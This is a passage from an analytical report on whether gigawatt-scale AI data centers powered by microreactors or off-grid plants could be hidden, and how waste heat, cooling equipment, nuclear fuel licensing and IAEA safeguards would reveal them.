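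Helium-cooled reactors do not need water from local aquifers, as NEI Magazine notes. But the helium only moves heat from the core to the generator, so the plant still has to release its waste heat into the air. Air that warms by 20°C carries away about 24 kilojoules per cubic meter, so removing 2 GW of waste heat takes about 83,000 cubic meters of air a second. At a typical air speed of 3 meters a second, the cooling coils would need an area of about 28,000 square meters, or about four soccer fields.

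Cooling towers that evaporate water take up less room, but they would use about 70 million liters a day and produce white plumes in cold weather. A plant could also draw water from a river and return it 10°C warmer, but that would take 48 cubic meters a second, the whole flow of a small river.

Two gigawatts of heat spread over a square kilometer is about twice the power the midday sun delivers to that area, and it continues all night. It should therefore be easiest to see in infrared images on a clear winter night, when the ground around the plant is cold. But an infrared camera measures surface temperature, and most of the heat leaves in moving air.

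The free thermal images from the Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters across. If the coolers were grouped in a single bank, they would fill roughly three pixels and stand out clearly. If each reactor had its own cooler, the same equipment would be spread over a square kilometer and cover only about 3% of it. This would raise the average temperature in a pixel by around 0.6°C, no more than the ordinary difference between neighboring patches of ground, so an analyst would need sharper infrared images to pick out each cooler.

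Ordinary photographs may be just as useful. Large air coolers have fans up to about 10 meters across, which are easy to count in an image with 31-centimeter pixels. An analyst can use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the plant discards, and so how much electricity it makes.

Deep Fission, another company in the federal program, plans to lower reactors that produce 25 MW of heat into boreholes about a mile deep. The turbines and coolers would still be visible on the surface.

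### Buildings, fences and trucks

Nobody has built a gigawatt site out of microreactors, so its area can only be estimated. Unity is the size of a 20-foot shipping container, and 1,070 of them side by side would cover less than two hectares. But each reactor also needs shielding, a generator, a cooler and room for a crane. If each 1 MW unit took up 900 square meters, the plant would cover just under 1 km². If 5 MW units took up 2,500 square meters each, 220 of them would cover 0.55 km².

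A conventional American nuclear plant of about 1 GW needs a little more than a square mile (2.6 km²) of land. On these figures, a microreactor plant would need between 1% and 5% as much land as the 60 km² Abu Dhabi solar project. The data center might then be as large as its power plant.

Software would have trouble finding such a site because there are no known examples to train a model on. But a person with a sharp image could look for the plant's grid of 100 to 4,000 nearly identical units with coolers, and for the absence of smokestacks, a gas pipeline and large fuel tanks.

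The site would probably also have heavy security. Large American nuclear plants have double fences with a cleared strip between them, floodlights, vehicle barriers and armed guards. Valar wants hundreds of reactors to share one security force and staff, according to Move the Needle. A fence around a square kilometer would be about 4 km long. Military bases and prisons have similar fences, but the coolers for 2 GW of heat would distinguish this site from them.

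Road traffic is a weaker clue. Kaleidos traveled on one trailer, so delivering 1,070 such reactors over two years would take about ten loads a week, while the panels for a solar plant of the same output would fill 13,000 shipping containers. Larger reactors may need several loads each. Even the small Ward 250 filled three military cargo planes when Valar flew it to Utah in parts, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. Concrete for foundations and shielding would add many more truckloads, but any large building site has similar traffic.

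### Reactors that states already have

A government could power a gigawatt data center without waiting for microreactor factories, because one large civil reactor produces about a gigawatt, as much as 200 of Valar's planned units. But the reactor's location is public, and if it stopped supplying the grid, other power plants would have to replace that gigawatt. The change would show up in electricity statistics and probably in fuel purchases.

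Scher and Thiergart use naval reactors as the basis for arguing that a state might generate substantial power covertly. A gigawatt would take five carrier reactors, the number on two and a half American aircraft carriers. The United States has only 11 carriers, and other countries track where they are. A submarine reactor delivers something like 30 MW to the propeller, so a gigawatt would require keeping more than thirty submarines in port, nearly half the American fleet.

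Most of a warship's power also goes to its propellers. A Nimitz-class carrier's two reactors deliver about 190 MW to the propeller shafts, and the ship would need new generators to turn that into electricity for a data center. The navy could instead build extra reactors and install them on land, where it already runs a few to train crews. This is the most plausible version of Scher and Thiergart's argument, because a navy has its own reactor designers, suppliers and fuel. But a land site with five such reactors would have to discard at least 2 GW of heat, as would a site with microreactors.

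Naval cores have one advantage for a secretive operator: some run for 25 years or more without new fuel. But warships seldom use full power. A core that could run for 25 years at an average of a quarter of full power would last only about six years in a data center that needed full power all the time.

Floating power plants are closer to what a data center needs because they are designed to make electricity. The US Army ran a 10 MW reactor on a converted cargo ship in the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 until the mid-1970s. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a 144-meter barge, has supplied the Arctic port of Pevek since 2019. Its two reactors together produce 70 MW, so a gigawatt would take 15 such barges.

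Russia has used a barge to deliver tens of megawatts of nuclear power to a remote coast without building a plant there. Construction took about 12 years, and journalists and environmental groups followed the barge on its way to the Arctic, so the project is not evidence that a state could do this unnoticed. Each of the barge's reactors produces about 150 MW of heat, so 15 barges would release more than 3 GW into the sea. In an Arctic harbor, satellite images would probably show open water where there should be ice.

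The most famous hidden reactor powered Camp Century, an American base in tunnels under the Greenland ice. The army brought the reactor in as parts, assembled it in under three months in 1960 and ran it for almost three years, until 1963. This shows that a small crew can install and run a reactor in a very remote place.

But it produced less than 2 MW of electricity, so a gigawatt would take at least 500 of them. The ice was also a poor place for a source of heat. The tunnels kept closing in as the ice moved, and soldiers had to keep cutting back the roof above the reactor. If all 3 GW of heat from a gigawatt site went into the ice, it would melt about 8 tons every second.

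Camp Century was public knowledge too. The army invited journalists and made a film about the base, which it presented as a center for polar research. It kept secret a plan to put as many as 600 nuclear missiles in tunnels under the ice. It never installed any, and the plan became public only in the 1990s, more than thirty years after the reactor shut down.

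## Following the nuclear fuel: licenses, accounting and inspections

A microreactor site needs no pipeline and few fuel deliveries, but governments watch uranium far more closely than gas or diesel because uranium can be used in bombs. An American company that ordered fuel for a gigawatt site would leave a record of contracts and license applications years before its reactors started. A country with nuclear weapons could fuel a site of the same size from its own fuel plants, and no treaty would require it to show that fuel to international inspectors.

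### From the mine to the storage pad

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily in a reactor. A conversion plant turns mined uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, and a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into solid fuel.

Whoever holds the uranium has to keep records of it, and a national regulator checks those records. In countries without nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them too. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to make sure nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

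| Stage | Who records the uranium | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | mining company, export authority | national production figures |
| Conversion | plant operator, regulator, IAEA | the plant's capacity |
| Enrichment | plant operator, regulator, IAEA | supply contracts that companies announce |
| Fabrication | fuel maker, regulator, IAEA | the factory's location and license |
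| Transport | sender, receiver, carrier, regulators | little before the shipment arrives |
| Loading | reactor operator, regulator, IAEA | start-up announcements |
| Used-fuel storage | reactor operator, regulator, IAEA | storage casks in satellite images |

In the United States, companies report every transfer of a gram or more of uranium-235 in enriched uranium to a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The sender and the receiver report separately, so a missing drum shows up as a mismatch. The database is not public, but because of it the federal government should know where all the enriched uranium in civilian hands is.

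Several microreactors use a coated fuel called TRISO. Each particle is about a millimeter wide, with a uranium kernel inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide that trap the radioactive products. A factory presses thousands of particles into each piece of graphite. Each kernel holds less than a thousandth of a gram of uranium, so a gigawatt site would use tens of billions of particles a year. Inspectors cannot count particles, so they weigh and sample the material at the factory and count the finished pieces afterward.

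Very few factories can make TRISO fuel, so an observer has few sites to watch. American regulators approved TRISO production at Framatome's plant in Richland, Washington, in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (2026). Garrish lists four companies in a federal pilot program for new fuel production lines and marks only one, Standard Nuclear, as authorized to work with the more highly enriched uranium that many microreactors need.

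Used fuel stays in the accounts after it leaves the reactor. Operators of large plants cool it under water for some years and then seal it in steel and concrete casks, which are often about 6 meters tall and stand on an open pad. A year's worth of ordinary fuel for a gigawatt would fill one or two casks. TRISO fuel takes up much more room because it is mostly graphite.

### Ordinary fuel and HALEU

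Large power reactors use low-enriched uranium with up to 5% uranium-235. Many microreactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which has between 5% and 20%. A small core has a large surface for its volume, so more neutrons escape before they can split an atom. Extra uranium-235 makes up for the loss and lets the core run for years without refueling.

Some of the reactors that went critical in 2026 use HALEU, and others use fuel enriched to less than 5%. According to Garrish, Antares and Valar use TRISO fuel enriched to 19.75% uranium-235, just below the 20% at which uranium counts as highly enriched. Aalo uses fuel enriched to 4.95%, of the same type as today's large reactors, and the test core for Deployable Energy's Unity was also enriched to less than 5%. An observer who watched only the HALEU supply could therefore miss a site powered by Aalo's reactors.

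### Eighteen tons a year

Burn-up is the heat a metric ton of fuel produces before the operator removes it. Generating a gigawatt of electricity takes about 3 GW of heat, or 1,095 gigawatt-days a year. At a burn-up of 60 gigawatt-days per metric ton, at which about 6% of the uranium atoms have split, the site uses about 18 metric tons of fuel a year (1,095 ÷ 60).

The first cores need much more, because a reactor that runs for five years without refueling has to start with five years of fuel. The table shows how both amounts change with burn-up.

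| Burn-up (gigawatt-days per ton) | Fuel used per year | First cores lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37 tons | 183 tons |
| 60 | 18 tons | 91 tons |
| 120 | 9 tons | 46 tons |

Large reactors reach about 50 gigawatt-days per ton with ordinary fuel. Some TRISO designs aim for more than 100, but a very small core may fall well short of 60 because it cannot sustain a chain reaction for as long. The 18-ton figure is therefore probably too low for a site with the smallest reactors.

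A gigawatt site's fuel purchases would not stand out in world uranium totals. Making 18 tons of HALEU takes roughly 770 tons of natural uranium, a little over 1% of what the world's mines produce in a year, and about the same share of world enrichment capacity. A site that used ordinary fuel at 30 gigawatt-days per ton would need 37 tons a year, while existing power reactors use something like 7,000. Buying HALEU would be easier to notice than buying ordinary fuel because so few plants make HALEU.

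### How much HALEU there is

Centrus Energy's 16-centrifuge plant in Piketon, Ohio, is the only one in the United States that produces HALEU. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Centrus Reaches 900 Kilogram Mark for HALEU Production* (2025) describes the plant's output as the first of its kind in the country. According to POWER Magazine, the plant had made more than 1,900 kg by June 2026, including 900 kg in the final year of its contract.

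The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questions whether the plant made another 1,000 kg after June 2025. POWER Magazine reports that Centrus said it finished the last 900 kg in mid-June, two weeks early, which makes the additional production more likely.

Those weights are for uranium hexafluoride, which is about one-third fluorine by weight. The 900 kg contains about 600 kg of uranium, 3% of what a gigawatt site would use in a year. Everything the plant has made since 2023 would fuel the site for less than four weeks.

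Centrus has a $900 million order from the Department of Energy and plans to expand production to 12 tons a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. If that means tons of uranium, the expanded plant would make only two thirds of the fuel a gigawatt site needs each year. It would take more than seven years to make the site's first cores, which last five years.

Several developers are already waiting for this fuel. The largest plan, which Meta is supporting with advance payments for power, is Oklo's 1.2 GW campus near the Centrus plant. Under a letter of intent, Centrus would fuel up to five of Oklo's reactors from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Garrish puts each reactor at 50 to 75 MW, so five would supply at most 375 MW, less than a third of the campus's planned capacity.

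Radiant and Antares both announced fuel contracts long before they will receive any fuel. Radiant signed a binding contract in September (World Nuclear News, *Centrus to supply Radiant with microreactor fuel*, 2026). Antares followed nine days later, with deliveries due to begin by the end of the decade (World Nuclear News, *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract*, 2026).

Until Centrus expands, developers depend on HALEU from the Department of Energy. The department promised some to five companies in April 2025, three more recipients that August, and Radiant and NASA in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). It named the recipients but not the amounts. The promises are conditional and cover projects such as a single reactor at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado and a spacecraft that needs 20 kW of electricity.

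Russia has been the only country to sell HALEU commercially, and American law now bars imports of Russian uranium unless the government grants a waiver. So for the next few years, an order big enough for a gigawatt site would require more HALEU than the American industry can make. Every other developer waiting for fuel would have a reason to ask who had placed the order.

### What American licensing makes public

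The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Developers can apply under the older Part 50 or Part 52 rules, or under the newer Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Under Part 53, the NRC will match security requirements to the level of risk and let developers complete licensing in stages.

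The NRC has proposed another set of rules, Part 57, mainly for microreactors. It would let the agency approve whole fleets and license reactor factories, and is meant to shorten reviews to 6 to 12 months, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). As of October 2026, Part 57 was still a proposal. If it becomes final, observers will have less warning of each new site, and probably fewer documents to read, because the NRC will already have reviewed the design.

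A reactor owner also needs permission to possess the fuel. Part 70 of the NRC's rules covers this permission, which the agency often grants in the same document as the reactor license. A factory that loads fuel before shipping a reactor would need the same permission. Part 74 requires operators to measure and count their uranium and report losses, and Part 73 sets out the guards, fences and alarms they need. The NRC proposed changes to materials licensing in June (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*).

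HALEU needs more protection than ordinary reactor fuel. HALEU enriched to 10% or more falls into a stricter security class once a factory or shipment holds 10 kg of uranium-235. At a burn-up of 60 gigawatt-days per ton, a Kaleidos core that lasted five years would contain about 106 kg of uranium, including 21 kg of uranium-235. Each delivery would therefore exceed the threshold, and its guards, drivers and officials would know where it was going.

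The NRC publishes most of an application online, including the location and reactor design, along with the environmental review and its staff's questions. It invites people affected by the project to request a hearing. It withholds security plans, detailed fuel accounts and trade secrets. An outsider would learn that an applicant wanted to build 200 reactors at a particular place, but not how much fuel was there on a given day.

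### The Department of Energy and the military

The Department of Energy can authorize reactors on its own behalf without an NRC license. Its staff review the developer's preliminary safety analysis and then the final one. According to Garrish, the department approved the preliminary analysis for Deployable Energy's test on May 22, 2026, and the final one on June 11, and the reactor went critical on June 30. An observer who waited for the first approval would have had 39 days' notice.

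The department announced these approvals, but unlike the NRC, it does not have to publish the underlying documents or hold a hearing. A May 2025 executive order directs the department to use its legal powers to approve privately funded reactors on its land that would power AI data centers. A gigawatt site built that way might never have a public NRC application.

Reactors that the armed forces acquire for military purposes can also operate without an NRC license. So far the services have been fairly open about their plans. The Air Force has named Radiant, Westinghouse Government Services and Antares as possible suppliers, and Radiant says it will deliver its reactor to Buckley in 2028. But the armed forces could classify a project, and the public would then have no licensing record to consult.

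Reactors approved by the Department of Energy or the military may leave less paperwork, even if they are later sold commercially. Under the October rule, a company applying for a commercial license can cite that approval as evidence that its design is safe. The NRC says the company must still explain any changes to the design or the site. The application would therefore show where the reactor was going, though some of the safety evidence could stay in government files.

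### What states have to tell the IAEA

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Almost every other country has accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors compare the country's records with what they find on site, and use seals and cameras to track material between visits.

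A country must send the IAEA the design of a new reactor as soon as it decides to build or authorize one. An older rule let it wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The change matters for microreactors because companies built some of the 2026 test reactors in less than a year. Iran is the only country that refuses the newer rule, according to *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025).

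The original agreements focused on places that countries had declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplement that countries can choose to sign, gives inspectors more information about the whole fuel industry, including mines, and lets them visit other sites at short notice. In 2023 it was in force in 142 of the countries with comprehensive agreements, but not in 45 others. Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia as the countries without it in force that have significant nuclear activities or plans. Saudi Arabia is the most relevant here because it plans both nuclear power and very large AI data centers.

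The IAEA keeps most of what it learns confidential. It would know that a country had a gigawatt of microreactors and how much uranium they held, but it would have no general duty to tell the public or an AI inspectorate. It also wouldn't need to know what the electricity was used for. Governments that wanted to use its records to check compliance with an AI agreement would have to negotiate access to them.

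### Weapon states and military fuel

The five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements with the IAEA, under which they offer a list of facilities and the agency chooses whether to inspect any. Findlay finds that the agency usually spends little or nothing on these inspections. China had 30 reactors under construction in August 2024, and none of them will be under IAEA safeguards.

Four other countries have nuclear weapons. India has put most of its civilian facilities under safeguards through a special agreement. Israel and Pakistan have accepted safeguards only on particular facilities, and North Korea no longer allows inspections.

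Countries without nuclear weapons can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards under their agreements with the IAEA, but only for a military purpose other than explosives, which in practice means submarine reactors. A country must first agree on terms with the IAEA and report how much material it is withdrawing. As of 2025 no country had done this, although Australia and Brazil had begun talks about doing so for submarines.

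A government might try to apply the same clause to reactors for a military data center. Inspectors could then lose track of the fuel, but the request would be extraordinary. Other governments would want to know why a country needed 18 tons of fuel a year for a military purpose on land, so the exception is less useful to a secretive state than it seems.

### Small reactors, sealed cores and few inspectors

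IAEA staff expect microreactors to be hard to inspect. In *Safeguards by design*, Whitlock, Newton and Lee point out that the agency used to have a decade or more to prepare while a country built a reactor, and that it could often reuse methods from similar plants. The new designs take less time to build, and the IAEA has little practical experience with most of them.

Sealed cores are one of the main worries because a factory could load the fuel, close the reactor and ship it, and inspectors in the receiving country would never see inside. Whitlock and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to check the design in the supplier's country and might need to seal the core there. If the factory is in the United States, Russia or China, the comprehensive agreement does not apply, and the IAEA would need that government's permission.

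Inspectors also rely on surprise visits, which discourage cheating because operators can't predict them. But a team that has to charter a plane to an island cannot arrive unannounced, and according to an IAEA presentation, scattering reactors across remote places would weaken this deterrent.

A gigawatt site would instead have hundreds or thousands of reactors in one place. Inspectors could easily make surprise visits, but their workload would be large. The IAEA made 2,324 inspections worldwide in 2023. One visit a year to each of 1,070 Kaleidos reactors would raise that by 46%, although inspectors at a single site could check many reactors in a day. In *Viewpoint*, Madden quotes Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describing its work as more "financially strained than ever before".

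Remote monitoring could reduce the number of visits. Whitlock and colleagues suggest measuring the heat and electricity a microreactor produces, because its output shows how much fuel it should have used. At a data center, the same measurements would also show roughly how much power the computers could draw. An AI inspectorate needs this figure, and could get it if the IAEA and the country agreed to share it.

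### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria secretly built a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in its eastern desert, at a site often called Al Kibar. American officials later said construction began in 2001. Their analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside it. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it had started operating, and the United States told the IAEA about it the following April.

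Safeguards therefore played no part in finding the reactor. For years afterward, Syria obstructed the investigation and cleared the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site* (2025). The agency's board declared Syria in breach of its obligations the same year.

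The fuel took even longer to trace. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three related locations and found processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). By then the Assad government was close to falling, and its successor agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access. In July 2026 the new government reported another site to the IAEA. The agency made its first visit with full access in August, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

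The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that excavation at Deir ez-Zor had uncovered a cooling system that the IAEA found consistent with a reactor. The reactor had been rubble for 19 years. Inspectors also established that Syria had run a plant to make the reactor's fuel and had a separate store for fuel, scrap and waste. According to Israel National News, they found several tons of nuclear material at the site Syria had reported.

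Syria hid both a reactor and its fuel plant while under safeguards, which is strong evidence against relying on fuel records alone. But the reactor would have produced only about 25 MW of heat, less than 1% of what a gigawatt site needs. It also used natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. Even in efficient modern designs, natural uranium yields only about 7 gigawatt-days of heat per ton, so a gigawatt site would use more than 150 tons of it a year.

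The Al Kibar reactor had also never run, so it gave off no heat for a satellite to detect. A gigawatt site would release 3 GW of heat around the clock for as long as it trained a model. So although Al Kibar is a good guide to how long a country can hide a nuclear construction site, it is a poor guide to how long one could hide a large working plant.

### Whose fuel would give the site away

A private company could not realistically fuel a gigawatt of microreactors in secret. In the United States, it would need a license to build the reactors and permission to hold the uranium, and its supplier would report every delivery to the government. If the reactors used high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the company would also need more than the country's only producer could make. Using ordinary fuel would avoid that shortage, but the company would still need the licenses. The public would learn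 the site's location from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unless the company worked with the Department of Energy or the military, in which case the government would still know the location.

A country without nuclear weapons would probably declare its reactors and buy fuel abroad. The IAEA would know about the site, and so would the supplier's government, which would have to license the export. The country could still keep the electricity's purpose secret, so a foreign analyst who knew about a gigawatt of reactors in the desert might still have to work out from the buildings beside them that the country was training an AI model.

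A country that wanted to hide the reactors as well would need a secret source of fuel. The enrichment capacity that makes 18 tons of HALEU a year could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for more than 100 bombs a year. The IAEA designs its inspections to detect the diversion of enough material for a single bomb. Foreign intelligence services also look for enrichment plants much smaller than this, and a secret one would alarm them for reasons unrelated to AI.

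A nuclear-weapon state that makes its own fuel is the exception. Producing 18 tons of HALEU would take about 3% of Russia's enrichment capacity and probably less than a tenth of China's, and ordinary fuel would take less. Neither country would have to declare the enrichment, the fuel factory or the reactors to the IAEA. There would be no fuel imports for outsiders to see, and the government could choose not to publish a license application.

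HALEU could also come from old weapons material. A ton of weapons-grade uranium makes nearly five tons of HALEU when diluted, so the site's first five-year cores would take about 19 tons of weapons-grade uranium, or just under 4 tons a year. The United States and Russia each have hundreds of tons. Outside estimates put China's stock at around 14 tons, too little for the first cores even if China gave up all of it, so its enrichment plants are a better place to look for signs of a Chinese site.

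The United States would find it harder than Russia or China to keep its fuel supply secret. Foreign suppliers generally sell it uranium only for non-military use, so a military site would depend on government stocks or on Centrus, a listed company that announces its contracts. Congress also approves the money for government orders. A public researcher would learn almost nothing from the fuel supply in Russia or China, and a rival government would learn about it only from its own spies and satellites.

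## Connecting a power plant to a data center, at 1 GW and below

An analyst who has found an isolated power plant still has to show that its electricity runs computers. The best evidence is the equipment that removes the computers' heat, which usually stands outdoors and looks much the same whether the power comes from panels, turbines or reactors. This evidence is stronger for larger sites, because few users other than data centers could need a gigawatt of cooling, while many ordinary buildings could need 10 MW.

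### A gigawatt of heat

A 1 GW site must continuously shed about 1 GW of heat, which water or air carries to equipment beside the data halls or on their roofs. Most sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water under very large fans, or air-cooled chillers, refrigeration units that blow outside air over hot coils.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the nonprofit research group measures data centers from outside, estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At 15 MW per fan, a gigawatt site would need 67 fans. Its towers would evaporate roughly 35 million liters of water a day, which a desert site would have to pipe in or pump from wells.

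Chillers don't need such a water supply, but they take up more room. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI, puts one chiller's capacity at a few hundred tons of refrigeration, or 1 to 2 MW of heat. At that capacity, removing a gigawatt of heat would take 500 to 1,000 chillers. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each, so a gigawatt site built the same way would have at least 12,000 fans.

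Microreactors would add coolers for about 2 GW of their own waste heat. An analyst would have to count these coolers separately, starting with those nearest the turbines.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of cooling in an image, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans and the area each unit covers. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts those measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units gives the total heat the site can remove.

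Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the analyst divides the total by an allowance for them to get the power of the computing equipment, known as IT power. The analyst then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the whole site's peak power.

The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, mainly because an image does not show how hard the equipment is working. Observed errors have been smaller. The model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where the researchers learned the true capacity, and elsewhere they were 77% to 118% of a reference value. But the researchers had tuned the model on that reference data, so these are not independent tests. More cautiously, they expect 80% of IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is about 0.7 to 1.4 GW for a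 site estimated at 1 GW.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. The model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the building was too small for that much power. Standard Amazon buildings pose a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

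Estimating computing from power adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists only two AI sites with more than 1 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, while Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW and 818,000. Colossus 2 gets 50% more computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI often infers which chips a site uses from sales to its owner, but an inspector of an undeclared site may not know who owns it.

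### What an off-grid site would lack

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where high-voltage lines meet transformers. It assumes that even a site with its own power plant will eventually connect to the grid. A permanently off-grid site needs no connection to public lines, but it still needs its own transformers and switches.

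If a site has no substation, an inspector loses a second way to estimate its power. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists by a trained imagery analyst, uses xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis as an example. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The analyst saw another of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's plans. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

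Even when a site has a substation, it is less useful as visible evidence in some countries. The analyst notes that operators in the United Arab Emirates may put substations indoors because of the heat, and Chinese substations often have a building over them too.

Backup generators are also an uncertain clue. A commercial solar site will almost certainly have engines for cloudy spells, but a government site that pauses its computing during them may have none, and a reactor site could rely on spare reactors. Epoch AI finds that even among grid-connected sites, the largest increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak load. Generators look like rows of long, pale boxes and can resemble battery containers in a blurred image.

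Cooling is the only one of the three features that an off-grid site can't do without. Epoch AI's researchers also usually start with it. One of them, Jean-Stanislas Denain, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they often have little direct information about power and use cooling to estimate it.

### Finding the building and watching it grow

Measuring a known data center is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news and other databases. Once its researchers knew that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from about 15% a year earlier.

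That growth shows how much a small group can find in public sources, but not how well it would find a site that nobody had mentioned. FAS's analyst doubts that ordinary satellite images are suitable for discovering unreported data centers, because the halls can look too much like other large buildings. An off-grid site gives the search a better starting point, because existing maps already show nearly every very large solar field and an analyst can look around each one for a hall with cooling equipment.

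Satellite images are most useful during construction. FAS's analyst also tracked the building of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image showed the outline of the site and the start of a road on October 14, 2024, the day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

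By November 2025 much of the roof was in place. Before a hall is roofed, an analyst may be able to see how many rows of equipment it will hold. Larger sites give analysts more time to do this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites took, or were expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

### What a thermal image adds

A photograph can show that a data center is finished, but often can't show whether it is running. Thermal images can help because chillers, transformers and roofs warm up when the computers start. SatVu, a British company, launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. According to FAS, HotSat-2's pixels are as small as 3.5 meters across, so about 800 would fit inside one 100-meter Landsat pixel. At that resolution, an analyst could distinguish a bank of coolers from the hall beside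 it, although a single 5.5-meter fan would span less than two pixels.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can reveal when a site starts operating days or weeks before its owner announces it, and which transformers are carrying a load. SatVu sells these images to investors and gives no error rates. *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, by SynMax, which also sells monitoring, describes a 50 MW hall at the Vineland data center. The hall had a reported start date of October 2025 and all its rooftop cooling in place in March 2026, but a thermal review found that it was not operating.

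Searching a large area with thermal images would be slow. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so it would take about four scenes to cover the Abu Dhabi solar plant and more than 60,000 to cover a million square kilometers of desert. An inspector would do better to use thermal images on sites that already look suspicious in photographs.

Heat alone is not enough to identify what kind of computers a site holds. For example, the close-up SatVu uses to illustrate its data center service shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

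### Smelters, electrolyzers and bitcoin mines

A power plant with no transmission line must have a customer nearby. Overhead lines that carry a gigawatt need tall steel towers and usually a cleared strip of land, both easy to see from above. An operator can bury the cables instead, but the trench disturbs a long strip of ground. If the site distributes power at 34,500 volts, as in the design by Newkirk and colleagues, a gigawatt needs close to 30 circuits, each carrying about 36 MW. Running that many cables over tens of kilometers would be impractical.

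A missing power line is weaker evidence when the plant is new, because the line may be built later. Images taken several months apart would show whether a line is under construction or whether the plant has started operating without one.

Several industries use as much electricity as a large data center. The table gives rough figures for one that draws a constant gigawatt.

| User | What goes in or out | Share of power that becomes heat on site | What an inspector would see |
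|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 1.2 million tons of alumina in and 600,000 tons of metal out a year | about half | halls up to a kilometer long with roof vents, and a port or railway |
| Hydrogen plant | about 5 million liters of water in and 460 tons of hydrogen out a day | about a quarter | water treatment, and a pipeline or ammonia tanks |
| Desalination plant | about 7 million cubic meters of fresh water out a day | little, because most of it leaves in the water | a coastal site with seawater intakes and large pipes |
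| Bitcoin mine | data only | nearly all | long sheds or containers with walls of fans |
| Data center | data only | nearly all | large halls with chillers or cooling towers |

Smelters are the most likely of these to be as large as a gigawatt AI site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists a 1.2 GW load for the Maaden smelter in Saudi Arabia and 1.6 GW for the one in Bahrain. But a smelter has to move far more material than a data center, and its metal starts to freeze if the power fails for more than a few hours. An isolated solar field that sometimes cannot supply full power would be a poor match for a smelter.

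Desalination is an unlikely explanation for a gigawatt site's power use because the largest plants produce only about a million cubic meters of fresh water a day. It is plausible at 100 MW, which is enough to power one large plant.

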